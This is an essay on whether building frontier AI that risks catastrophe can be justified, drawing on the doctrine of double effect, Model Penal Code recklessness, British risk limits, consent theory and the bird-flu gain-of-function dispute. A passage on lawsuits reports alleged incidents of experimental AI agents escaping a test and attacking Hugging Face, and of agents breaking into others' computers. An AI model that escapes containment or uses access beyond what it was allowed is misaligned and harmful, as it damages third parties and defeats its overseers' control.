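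Most developers have several aims. T. M. Scanlon rejects the doctrine, but he gives a useful rule for such cases in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). A raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the enemy by killing civilians is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. Truman told Americans in August 1945 that Hiroshima was a military base. By Scanlon's rule, the damage to the base would have to justify the bombing without counting the shock of the city's destruction.

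The rule can reverse a favourable estimate. Suppose that releasing a model adds 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The company expects research on the released model to remove 2 points, and the public reaction to the model's deadly accidents to remove another 3. The total reduction of 5 points exceeds the increase of 4. But the public reaction would remove its 3 points only because people had died, so those points can't count towards the justification. The remaining reduction of 2 points is smaller than the increase.

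### Proportionality and safer routes

Moschella treats the proportionality condition largely as a matter of fairness to those who bear the harm. Many people read it as an instruction to add up benefits and subtract harms, but she argues that the goods at stake usually have no common scale. To check for fairness, commanders planning to bomb a factory in a crowded city can ask whether they would still do it if the people living nearby were their own captured soldiers. If they would not, they are giving the civilians' lives too little weight.

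A developer can ask whether it would accept a rival running the same experiment, with the same safeguards and the same chance of killing everyone. If it would call on the government to stop the rival, it is claiming a privilege it would deny to others. The developer has to imagine a rival exactly as careful as itself, or it will answer that the rival can't be trusted.

Even if a project is fair, its harms and benefits still have to be weighed. If it raises the overall risk of catastrophe, it is disproportionate for anyone whose reason for doing it was to lower that risk. A project that does lower the risk may still fail the doctrine's test because a safer one would do as well. For example, the cancers caused by the atmospheric nuclear tests that Sakharov opposed were a side effect, since the people who ordered the tests neither intended the cancers nor needed them to achieve their aims. But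 scientists could learn much of what they wanted by testing underground, with far less fallout.

Before training a new and more dangerous model, a developer should consider whether it could study the same fault in a weaker model or an existing one. If neither would do, it should be able to name the question it can answer only by studying the new model. Such questions may well exist, since some kinds of deception might appear only in more capable systems. If it trains the model, the developer should keep it off the internet and delete it after the study.

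These precautions take time and money. A careful developer may reply that it can't take them because a careless rival would pull ahead, leaving everybody worse off. Soldiers fighting a just war could make a similar argument, since each death weakens their side, but Walzer still expects them to accept extra danger to spare civilians. A developer therefore can't treat every loss to itself as a loss to humanity. The laws of war also require attackers to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and require each side to move civilians away from its military targets as far as is feasible. A developer can give a warning, but nobody can move out of range of a global catastrophe, so the developer has to rely much more on containing the model.

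### How finely to describe an intention

The oldest difficulty for the doctrine is that people can nearly always describe what they intend narrowly enough to leave out the harm. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, pointed out that the terror bomber strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, and could be delighted if they then came back to life. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a cruder case. A man instructed to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo kills the zookeeper, then says in court that he intended only to kill a mammal.

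Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the obvious remedy is to say that some harms are too close to what a person intends to count as side effects. Stuchlik (2021) notes in *The Closeness Problem* that it is hard to say how close is too close. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), McMahan considers someone who can stop an attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him from close range. Followers of Aquinas think the defender may intend only to stop the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. If we count the death as intended, we condemn a killing that many of them want to permit, but if we don't, it is hard to see why the terror bomber can't use the same excuse. According to *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, the strongest form of the objection may be a dilemma that nobody has solved.

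Quinn replies that the terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians in his plan and they die as a result, whether or not he strictly needs them dead. Moschella keeps the narrow account of intention and relies more on fairness. She thinks that someone who pushes a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people intends only to block the trolley with his body, but acts wrongly because it is unfair to force this on him. On either view, it would be wrong to release a model in the hope of a small disaster, even for someone who insists that they only needed governments to *believe* that hundreds had died.

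For most developers, the closeness problem concerns the risk they impose rather than the catastrophe itself, which is far from anything their plans require. A developer with a tested method of containment can plausibly say it intends to create a capability and merely foresees some risk to others. If a developer has no idea how to contain the model, creating it and exposing people to it are almost the same act, and the distinction between intending and foreseeing starts to resemble the one the man drew at the zoo.

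### Whether intention affects what we may do

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argues that it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions, and that he should think about what the bombs will do instead. She also imagines Alfred, who wants his sick wife dead and buys her what he thinks is poison. It is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that Alfred may give it to her, although wanting to kill her makes him a bad man. On this view, intention affects how we judge the person but not whether the act is permissible.

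Scanlon agrees, and develops the argument further in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thinks the doctrine appeals to us because we confuse deciding what to do with assessing how well somebody decided. In his view, terror bombing is wrong whatever the pilot intends, because only a military objective can justify killing civilians in war, and frightening the survivors is not one.

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) concedes that probably only a minority of moral philosophers now defend the doctrine, but he answers both of Thomson's cases. He argues that if a pilot who has already decided to terrorise the enemy asks whether he may kill children for that reason, we can tell him that he may not. He also argues that Alfred's case seems decisive only because Thomson judges permissibility by the facts and ignores what Alfred believes.

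McMahan also argues that critics of the doctrine risk having to give up the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If the terror bomber's victims can't complain about his intention because a tactical raid would have killed them anyway, then a man who is about to be murdered can't complain if you kill him first for his organs, yet most people think he can. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the distinction, but not to consequentialists, who reject it along with the doctrine.

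Builders can settle most cases without resolving the dispute between Thomson and McMahan. Suppose two companies train identical models with identical safeguards, one for safety research and the other for profit. Thomson would say that if one company may do this, so may the other. McMahan would probably agree, because he requires people only to avoid wrongful reasons, and wanting to make money is not wrongful in itself. They would disagree about someone who hopes for a small disaster but releases a model that safety research would have justified releasing anyway. McMahan would call the release wrong, while Thomson would condemn only the person. Regulators could ignore the motive in either case, since even McMahan thinks a commander may send a terror bomber on a justified raid if the bomber is the better pilot. But they should still consider motives as evidence, because a company that trains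 a model for profit has less reason to pay for safeguards that nobody will notice.

### Uncertain harms

Philosophers developed the doctrine mostly for harms that people foresee with near certainty, such as civilian deaths from bombing a munitions factory. Builders create a risk of harm that they hope will never happen, so almost all of them can truthfully deny intending the harm or using it as a means. Whether the doctrine permits their work therefore depends almost entirely on proportionality, and critics complain that this condition is so vague that other moral principles must be determining the verdict.

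Defenders can answer that the doctrine works well enough for risks in medicine, but those are easier to weigh than extinction risks. *Principle of Double Effect*, from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, contrasts a life-saving medicine that causes rare deaths with an acne medicine that does the same. We can accept the deaths only from the life-saving medicine, and that judgment is easy because we already know how much worse death is than acne. Hardly anyone has a settled view on whether it is right to accept a 1 percent chance of extinction now to remove a 3 percent chance later, and the doctrine does not supply one.

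The doctrine of double effect rules out some ways of building. A developer may not rely on harming people to achieve its goal, put everyone in serious danger for profit alone, or train a dangerous model when it could learn as much from a safer one. But a safety team that avoids all of these could not use the doctrine to decide whether a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is too high, or whether it needs anyone's permission to take that risk.

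## When taking the risk is reckless, and whether those exposed must agree

Courts often have to decide whether someone who meant no harm took too great a risk. Many American lawyers start from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), adopted in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The code is a model for legislators and has no legal force of its own, but by 1983 it had influenced new criminal codes in 34 states.

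### What makes a risk reckless

Under the *Model Penal Code*, people are reckless about a harm if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their conduct will cause it. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation.

Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a defendant consciously disregarded a risk, but this is easy to prove against a developer who has announced a 10 percent chance of extinction. A developer who says only that the risk is "not zero" has admitted knowing about some risk, but hasn't admitted knowing that it is large.

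Whether a risk is substantial depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm is trivial if the harm is a scratch on a parked car, but not if it is the collapse of a full stadium. Even one employee's share of the risk from AI could be substantial. A capabilities researcher whose work adds 10 in a million to the chance of extinction adds an expected 80,000 deaths.

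The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the code's reporter, who explained that someone with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create a substantial risk without being reckless. But believing that the purpose is good is not enough. A criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks describes awareness of the risk as a subjective test and justification as an objective one, so jurors ask what the defendant knew and then decide for themselves whether a reasonable person would have taken the risk. A developer who sincerely believes that building the technology is worth a 10 percent chance of extinction could therefore still be reckless.

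Developers might argue that they do not deviate grossly from normal conduct because all their competitors take the same risk. American judges have long rejected a similar argument in negligence suits. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions.

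The code grades killings by the killer's state of mind:

| State of mind | What it involves | Offence if someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Negligent homicide |
| Recklessness | Noticing the risk and taking it without a good enough reason | Manslaughter |
| Recklessness with extreme indifference to human life | Taking such a risk in a way that shows hardly any concern for whether people die | Murder |

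Two engineers doing the same work can therefore differ in culpability. One who has never considered that the work might cause extinction is at most negligent, while a colleague who believes the company's warnings is reckless unless the work is justified.

### A game with a revolver

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946) is a well-known case of recklessness that amounted to murder. In February 1945, 17-year-old James Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his 13-year-old friend William Long. Malone had loaded one cartridge into a five-chamber revolver. He held the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times, and the third pull fired the shot that killed him. Malone immediately said he was sorry. He testified that he had put the cartridge in a chamber where he did not expect it to go off. The jury accepted that he had not meant to kill Long but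 found him guilty of second-degree murder.

The judges upheld the conviction. They calculated that the gun had at least a 60 percent chance of firing, since three pulls use up three of the five chambers. They also held that murder requires malice but not a wish to kill, and that malice includes intentionally doing an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others".

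A developer can be reckless in taking a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even though the catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose Malone had used a gun with ten chambers and pulled the trigger once. A jury might hesitate to call that murder, but it would surely call it reckless, because the game had no purpose that could justify even a 10 percent chance of killing a boy. Malone could not excuse himself by saying that he hadn't expected the gun to fire, since anyone who takes a 10 percent risk expects no harm to result.

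The important difference between Malone and a careful developer is that Malone had no reason for acting. The developer claims to be saving lives and may spend heavily on precautions, which is hard to call callous. A company that skips a cheap safety test to release a model a week earlier is closer to Malone. Pennsylvania's judges are still working out how bad recklessness must be to count as malice, a question Dougherty (2026) considers in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin R. Peters*, the appeal of a drunk driver who killed two people.

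### Choosing the lesser evil

People accused of a crime can sometimes argue that they chose the lesser of two evils. *Justification*, an encyclopedia article, quotes section 3.02 of the code, under which conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid an evil is justifiable if that evil is greater than the one the law they broke was meant to prevent. The drafters had in mind someone who breaks a dike and floods a farm because it is the only way to save a town. The risk-reduction justification has the same form, since the developer imposes one risk on everybody to avoid a larger one.

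The judge or jury, rather than the builders, decides which evil is smaller, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022). Hoffheimer writes in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any version of the necessity defence, and that the states that did enact one restricted it heavily. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute, for example, requires the harm to be imminent, which would be hard to show for a catastrophe that may come some time in the next ten years.

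The code also limits the defence for people who helped to create the emergency. Under the Maine Legislature's *Competing Harms*, a typical version, people who were reckless in bringing about the situation, or in judging that their act was necessary, cannot use the defence against any charge that requires only recklessness. Suppose the river is threatening the town because the man at the dike ignored warnings and left a sluice open. He should still break the dike, since the townspeople would otherwise drown. But if the farmer dies, the man may be guilty of manslaughter, because his recklessness made the choice necessary.

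A company that cites a race it joined may be in a similar position. It may be right to stay in the race now and still be answerable for having helped to start it or speed it up. Whether it was reckless depends on what its founders knew when they joined. If they seriously estimated how much their entry would speed up the others and reasonably concluded that the effect was small, they weren't reckless, even if they were wrong. If they knew that a new competitor might make the others hurry and didn't try to estimate the effect, they were reckless about both the race and whether joining it was necessary. An engineer who joined the company last year did not create the race, but she can still be reckless in judging that her work is necessary.

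Companies that plead necessity must also show that they couldn't have stopped. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A pause by one company shows that the race doesn't force every developer to keep training every month, though it doesn't show that the company could stay out of the race for years.

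### Why criminal law rarely reaches the builders

Prosecutors can charge someone with manslaughter or murder only after a death, and nobody would be left to bring charges after an extinction. Two minor offences in the code might apply before any harm occurs. One is recklessly endangering another person, such as by pointing a gun at them. The other is recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe by fire, explosives or other dangerous means. But experts disagree widely about the risk from AI, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's share of it was substantial and unjustified. In other dangerous industries, legislators usually solve this problem by requiring licences and inspections, which give prosecutors specific rules to enforce. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no such law for AI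 by November 2026 and that President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves.

Opponents have therefore turned to civil courts. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. They don't have to prove recklessness, because they are asking a judge to stop an activity, not to punish anyone for it.

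The nonprofits use the chief executives' own estimates of catastrophe as evidence, and argue that the companies are right about the danger. They also object that no other industry is allowed to treat its own dangerous products as inevitable. Naming five companies at once helps them, because an order would also bind the rivals that each company cites as its reason for continuing, though not developers in China. The claim about extinction is probably harder to win, since a judge would have to halt an industry because of forecasts. The nonprofits have firmer evidence of harm that has already happened, such as AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

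California's suit against OpenAI comes closer to an ordinary accusation of recklessness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents that had escaped from a test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for the test, used a test environment with exploitable flaws and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the allegations are true, OpenAI knew of a danger and harmed someone by not taking precautions it could have taken, and competition with rivals would be a poor excuse for failing to monitor its own experiment.

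### One percent a year

Safety regulators have had to quantify the risk an organisation may impose on other people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial activity should not normally expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, or any worker to more than 1 in 1,000. Companies below these limits must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until it reaches about 1 in a million a year.

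A 10 percent chance that everyone will die within ten years is about 1 percent a year for each person, or 100 times the British limit for the public. But the 10 percent figure covers the whole field of AI, and the limit applies to a single operator. If five developers contributed equally, each would impose a risk of about 0.2 percent a year, or 20 times the limit. A developer would meet the limit only if it contributed about 1 percent or less of the field's risk.

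The limit was also set for accidents that kill a few people at a time. The regulator suggested that a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable. The stated risk of extinction is 50 times as high, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as an accident that kills 50.

Developers can fairly object that the 10 percent is a guess, while regulators base their figures for chemical plants on records of past failures, but the guess would have to be 100 times too high for the whole field to come within the limit for one operator. A better objection is that the limit applies to the risk an operator creates, with no allowance for any risk it removes. A chemical company can't get permission to exceed the limit by arguing that a careless rival would otherwise build the plant, because the regulator can refuse them both, whereas no regulator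 can currently refuse every AI developer in the world. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for creating such a regulator than for one careful developer to stop alone.

### Driving and other risks that nobody agreed to

The risk limit is higher for workers than for the public, partly because workers chose the job and get paid for it. Nobody asked the public whether it would accept a 1 percent annual risk from AI, but it isn't obvious that anyone had to, because people constantly put one another at risk without asking.

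Robert Nozick, a philosopher who thought that individual rights set strict limits on what others may do, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when putting someone at risk violates their rights. If any chance of killing someone did, nobody could drive a car, but if only actual harm did, people could play Russian roulette on strangers and wrong nobody so long as the gun didn't fire. Nozick doubted that there was a principled cut-off between the two and turned to compensation. A community can let people take risks provided that they compensate anyone they harm, or it can forbid the risks and compensate those whom the ban seriously disadvantages. He thought that someone who may not drive because of epilepsy deserves compensation, since driving matters in most people's lives, but that someone who may not play Russian roulette on others does not.

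Compensation cannot make extinction acceptable, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. It may not work for smaller disasters either. The nonprofits in the San Francisco suit cite an amended prospectus in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The remaining option is a ban, and developers would have a weak claim to be compensated for it, since few people need to train frontier models to live a normal life.

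In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk. He argues that others may override this right only when the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because drivers put each other at risk but are all better off than if nobody could drive.

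On Hansson's view, the size of a risk matters because of what it does to each person who bears it, and a large benefit to some people can't make up for an unfair risk to others. This is a good answer to Decker, who argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who object to AI on grounds of rights are hypocrites if they drive. Decker adds that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has already accepted consequentialism.

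The stated risk from AI is also about 400 times the risk from all driving combined, which kills about 1,600 people in Great Britain each year, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. Drivers have to pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits that other people set, and those who drive drunk can go to prison. Driving still isn't perfectly fair, especially to people who can't afford a car, but frontier developers accept much less control by the people they endanger.

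It is harder to say whether building frontier AI could meet Hansson's condition. Many people already benefit from AI, and nearly everyone would if it led to a cure for cancer. But a farmer who has never used a model faces the same chance of extinction as a founder with billions of dollars in shares, and the farmer has no comparable way to endanger the founder. Sharing the profits more widely would make the system fairer, but it would not satisfy someone who would rather have neither the money nor the risk.

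The careful developer can reply that its entry works to everyone's advantage by lowering the risk they already face, which is true if its estimate is right. But Hansson's condition applies to the whole system of risk-taking, and a race can be bad for everyone even if one competitor makes it slightly safer.

### What people lose when the harm never comes

John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) explains why being put at risk might wrong someone who never comes to harm. Suppose I set a trap on one of the paths you could take home. Even if you take another path, I have removed a safe option, and Oberdiek thinks this reduces your autonomy. But in his view people have a right only against unjustified risks, which is how he answers Nozick.

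On Oberdiek's view, a global risk is especially serious because it leaves people no safe option. People who fear flying can take the train, but people who fear AI can't move out of its reach. The careful developer can again reply that its rivals had already removed the safe options. This is a good reply for a latecomer that lowers the total risk, but not for a company that was among the first to build AI.

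Oberdiek thinks contractualism can help decide which risks are justified. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Take a vaccine that protects every child from a 1 in 1,000 chance of death but kills one child in a million. Each child has good reason to accept it beforehand, but a few children will die from it, and some contractualists think their complaints should count in full. This dispute matters less for extinction, because everyone would suffer the same fate.

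Even so, some people have more reason than others to reject the risk beforehand. A healthy ten-year-old in Britain has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the next year, so an added 1 percent risk would make her death more than 100 times as likely. A 65-year-old's chance is already roughly 1 percent, so it would about double. The older person also has more to gain from faster medical advances, while the child could wait. The child could therefore reasonably reject a principle that let companies race at this level of risk when they could all slow down. It would be harder for her to reject a principle that let one developer reduce the danger when nobody could stop the others.

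### Whether a fair process can replace agreement

Requiring everyone to agree would go too far. One person could then veto a project that made everyone else much safer, and children can't give valid consent.

Builders might instead appeal to what people would agree to if asked. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, which he thinks only advanced AI could plausibly provide. He offers no evidence for this and does not say how large a risk he means. Refusing the risk now also doesn't mean giving up the technology forever. As Carlsmith notes, many proposals for restraining AI development are meant to buy time to learn how to make it safe. Doctors may presume consent when a patient is unconscious and will die without treatment, but they have to ask a patient who is awake. Humanity is like the patient who is awake, because governments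 can ask people through elections and public inquiries.

A fair process is the most realistic substitute for everyone's agreement. We accept risks from power stations and new medicines that we never approved ourselves, because an accountable body examined the evidence and could have refused approval. For frontier AI, such a body would need to see each developer's risk estimates and hear from people who might bear the risk without sharing the profits. It would also need the power to stop a project, even one already under way. The lack of a law against building is not permission, since legislators may not have decided yet.

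Even a good national process would leave most people out. About 96 percent of the world's population lives outside the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and people not yet born can't vote anywhere. An international agreement would represent more of those exposed, though governments that don't answer to their own citizens would speak for many of them. A fair process also can't make every risk acceptable. If a majority voted to take a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, it would be imposing that risk on the minority, and winning the vote wouldn't be enough to justify doing so.

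A developer can't create this process alone, but it can publish its estimates, support a regulator that can refuse it permission, and commit to obeying a refusal. If it lobbies against such a regulator, it can no longer excuse itself by saying there was nobody to ask. An employee can check whether her company has supported or opposed such a regulator before she relies on the idea that the public would have agreed.

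## Weighing risk against benefit in public: gain-of-function research

Virologists who do gain-of-function research have had to publicly defend the claim that making pathogens more dangerous helps prevent pandemics, which is much like the risk-reduction justification. Advisory boards, hired consultants and successive US administrations have examined that claim since 2011, and in 2026 the US government banned federal funding for the experiments it considers most dangerous.

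### Two bird flu studies and two pauses

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that was contagious among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both studies, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Both teams wanted to learn which genetic changes health officials should look for in wild viruses.

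*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that a US biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Its members feared that somebody would use the details to make a weapon. Early in 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but they did not end it until January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). Both papers had come out by then. Soon 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar work on H7N9, another bird flu. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) pointed out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that there were no international rules for deciding whether they should.

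The researchers had called and ended the first pause themselves, but the White House imposed the second in October 2014, after accidents at Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratories. The second pause stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses and was to last until the government had a policy for weighing risks against benefits.

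### One accident record, two estimates

Two supporters of the pause tried to calculate how many people the flu experiments might kill. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from US records of accidents with dangerous pathogens. Marc Lipsitch was then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby is a specialist in health security. Their calculation runs:

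1. Over 2,044 laboratory-years, staff working at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels of containment, caught four infections. That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
2. Models put the chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak at between 5 and 60 percent.
3. Each laboratory-year therefore carries a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic.
4. Flu pandemics have infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and this virus might kill anywhere from 1 to 60 percent of those infected.

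The result is an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory does the work. At the low end, this means a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills about 17 million people. (The paper gives 2 million as the lowest toll, which seems to be a slip, since its own inputs produce the larger number.)

Fouchier replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Using the same accident reports, he concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak far less often than once in 33 billion years.

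| Assumption | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections on record | Four in 2,044 laboratory-years | None of the four was viral, so fewer than one in 70,000 person-years |
| Better containment in Rotterdam | Not counted | Divides the risk by 10 |
| Vaccinating staff | Not counted separately | Cuts the risk by 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after an accident | Not counted separately | Cut it by a further 80% |
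| Chance that an infected worker spreads the virus | 5–60% | The same, divided by 100 because treated staff shed less virus, by 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets |
| Result | One pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than one outbreak in 33 billion years |

Fouchier's estimate of the risk is about 3.3 million times smaller than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, and 33 million times smaller than the high end. Most of the gap comes from the two divisions by 100. Without them, his result would be once in 3.3 million years. He justified dividing by 100 for quarantine by comparing the 100 or so people an adult meets in five days with the single partner a quarantined worker would see. In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had no data to support this figure.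 They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection quickly.

They also found errors in how he had used the record. If nobody has caught a virus in a given number of years, the true yearly rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, not one divided by it. Many of the staff in the accident reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the risk again to account for these counts their benefit twice.

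The most serious problem is that Fouchier's safeguards could all fail together. He multiplied their risk reductions as if the safeguards worked independently, but a worker who doesn't know she is infected will not take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. In three CDC accidents in 2014, staff took dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless or, in one case, free of dangerous flu virus. If that happened with an engineered flu virus, the people exposed would be in another building and probably unvaccinated.

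An extremely small estimate should also allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's model is badly mistaken and that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the low end of his critics' range. The overall risk is then at least 1 in a million a year, which is 33,000 times his estimate of 1 in 33 billion. Nobody can be sure enough of a single calculation about a new danger to accept a figure that low.

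Fouchier was right that his laboratory has more protection than an ordinary one at biosafety level 3. It has airtight cabinets, and staff handle animals in pairs. His critics agreed that a full assessment should allow for this. He also argued that H5N1 probably kills far fewer than 60 percent of the people it infects, because mild cases go unrecorded. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the evidence for that was weak but did not regard the question as settled.

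The government paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a fuller assessment, completed in 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. It judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious. Gryphon's figures cover the whole country, whereas the earlier estimates were for a single laboratory. If ten American laboratories did the work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give 0.1 to 1 percent a year, and Fouchier's would give one outbreak in more than 3 billion years. Gryphon's range is lower than the critics' but much closer to theirs than to Fouchier's.

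### What the experiments were good for

Supporters claimed the experiments would improve surveillance, by showing which wild viruses were closest to causing a pandemic, and would help governments choose which vaccines to prepare. They could cite CDC scientists, who reported sending teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples from there carried mutations that the ferret studies had identified. The scientists also said such markers had given early evidence that H7N9 was an immediate pandemic threat.

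Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody can tell whether CDC's decisions improved, because nobody knows whether the viruses it singled out were more dangerous than the rest. A critical article in Scientific American noted that researchers had never identified a flu strain as risky before it caused a pandemic. The virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic, for example, lacked a mutation that experts treated as a warning sign, so officials relying on that sign might have overlooked it. Some samples later turned out to carry the mutation, but it did not make the virus any worse.

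The experiments also had no clear effect on vaccines. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no change in preparations afterwards. The clearest scientific gain was proof that a few mutations could make H5N1 contagious in a mammal, which some experts had doubted. But Peter Palese, a prominent virologist who had questioned whether H5N1 was a major threat, still thought that results in ferrets could not show whether the virus would spread among people.

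Fouchier's defence of the work's safety weakened the case for its benefits. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. His critics answered that the work had been worth funding only if ferrets were a good guide to people. Suppose that only a quarter of the viruses made in such experiments are dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were, which is still large. But officials who use the results to decide which wild viruses to guard against will pick harmless ones three times out of four.

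Fouchier had already answered this objection by saying that scientists learn basic biology from ferrets, as immunologists do from mice, without assuming that every result carries over to humans. This is a reasonable defence of the science, but if the public had accepted the danger at all, it was to prevent pandemics. Builders of any dangerous technology should use the same assumptions to count the benefits as to count the risks. For example, an AI developer who calls a model too weak to do serious damage will find it hard to argue that studying it will reveal how dangerous models behave.

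### The safer-substitute test

Even if the experiments do more good than harm, a safer alternative might do the same good. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based this objection on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under the code, researchers may risk human life only if the benefits to humanity are large enough to offset the danger and cannot be obtained by safer means.

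Lipsitch and Galvani seem right to extend the Nuremberg Code to the flu studies, at least its requirement to look for a safer method. A defender of the studies could say that the code doesn't apply, because the judges wrote it for experiments on people and the subjects here were ferrets. But the people who would catch an escaped virus have not agreed to take part, as a volunteer in a medical trial has, and it would be strange if researchers owed them less care than they owe the volunteer.

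The requirement can rule out a project that looks good on its own. Imagine an experiment that would save an expected 10,000 lives through better surveillance and kill an expected 2,000 people through accidents, for a net gain of 8,000 lives. It would be the wrong choice if spending the same money on a flu vaccine that works against many strains would save 9,000 lives and endanger nobody. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that funders should always compare such an experiment with the best alternative use of the money, and that the real options for fighting flu included other laboratory research, new treatments and wider surveillance.

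Supporters of the experiments often appeal to benefits that nobody can foresee. The history of science gives them some reason to do so, but safer alternatives could also have unforeseen benefits, so the possibility of such benefits is not a reason to choose the dangerous option.

The test is harder to apply when only the dangerous experiment can answer the question. Proving that H5N1 can become contagious among mammals required making such a virus. It then matters whether anyone would act differently once they knew. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that governments should have been planning for an H5N1 pandemic anyway, and that the answer therefore did not justify the risk. They accepted that some of the paused research might pass a proper assessment, and did not want to end all of it permanently.

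In a later letter, Fouchier (2015) objected that many of the arguments against his work apply equally to research on natural pathogens, which hardly anyone wants to stop. This is true of arguments about the accident rate. But a worker who catches a new and contagious strain could start a pandemic, whereas catching a flu strain that is already going round adds one case to an existing outbreak.

### From case-by-case review to a ban

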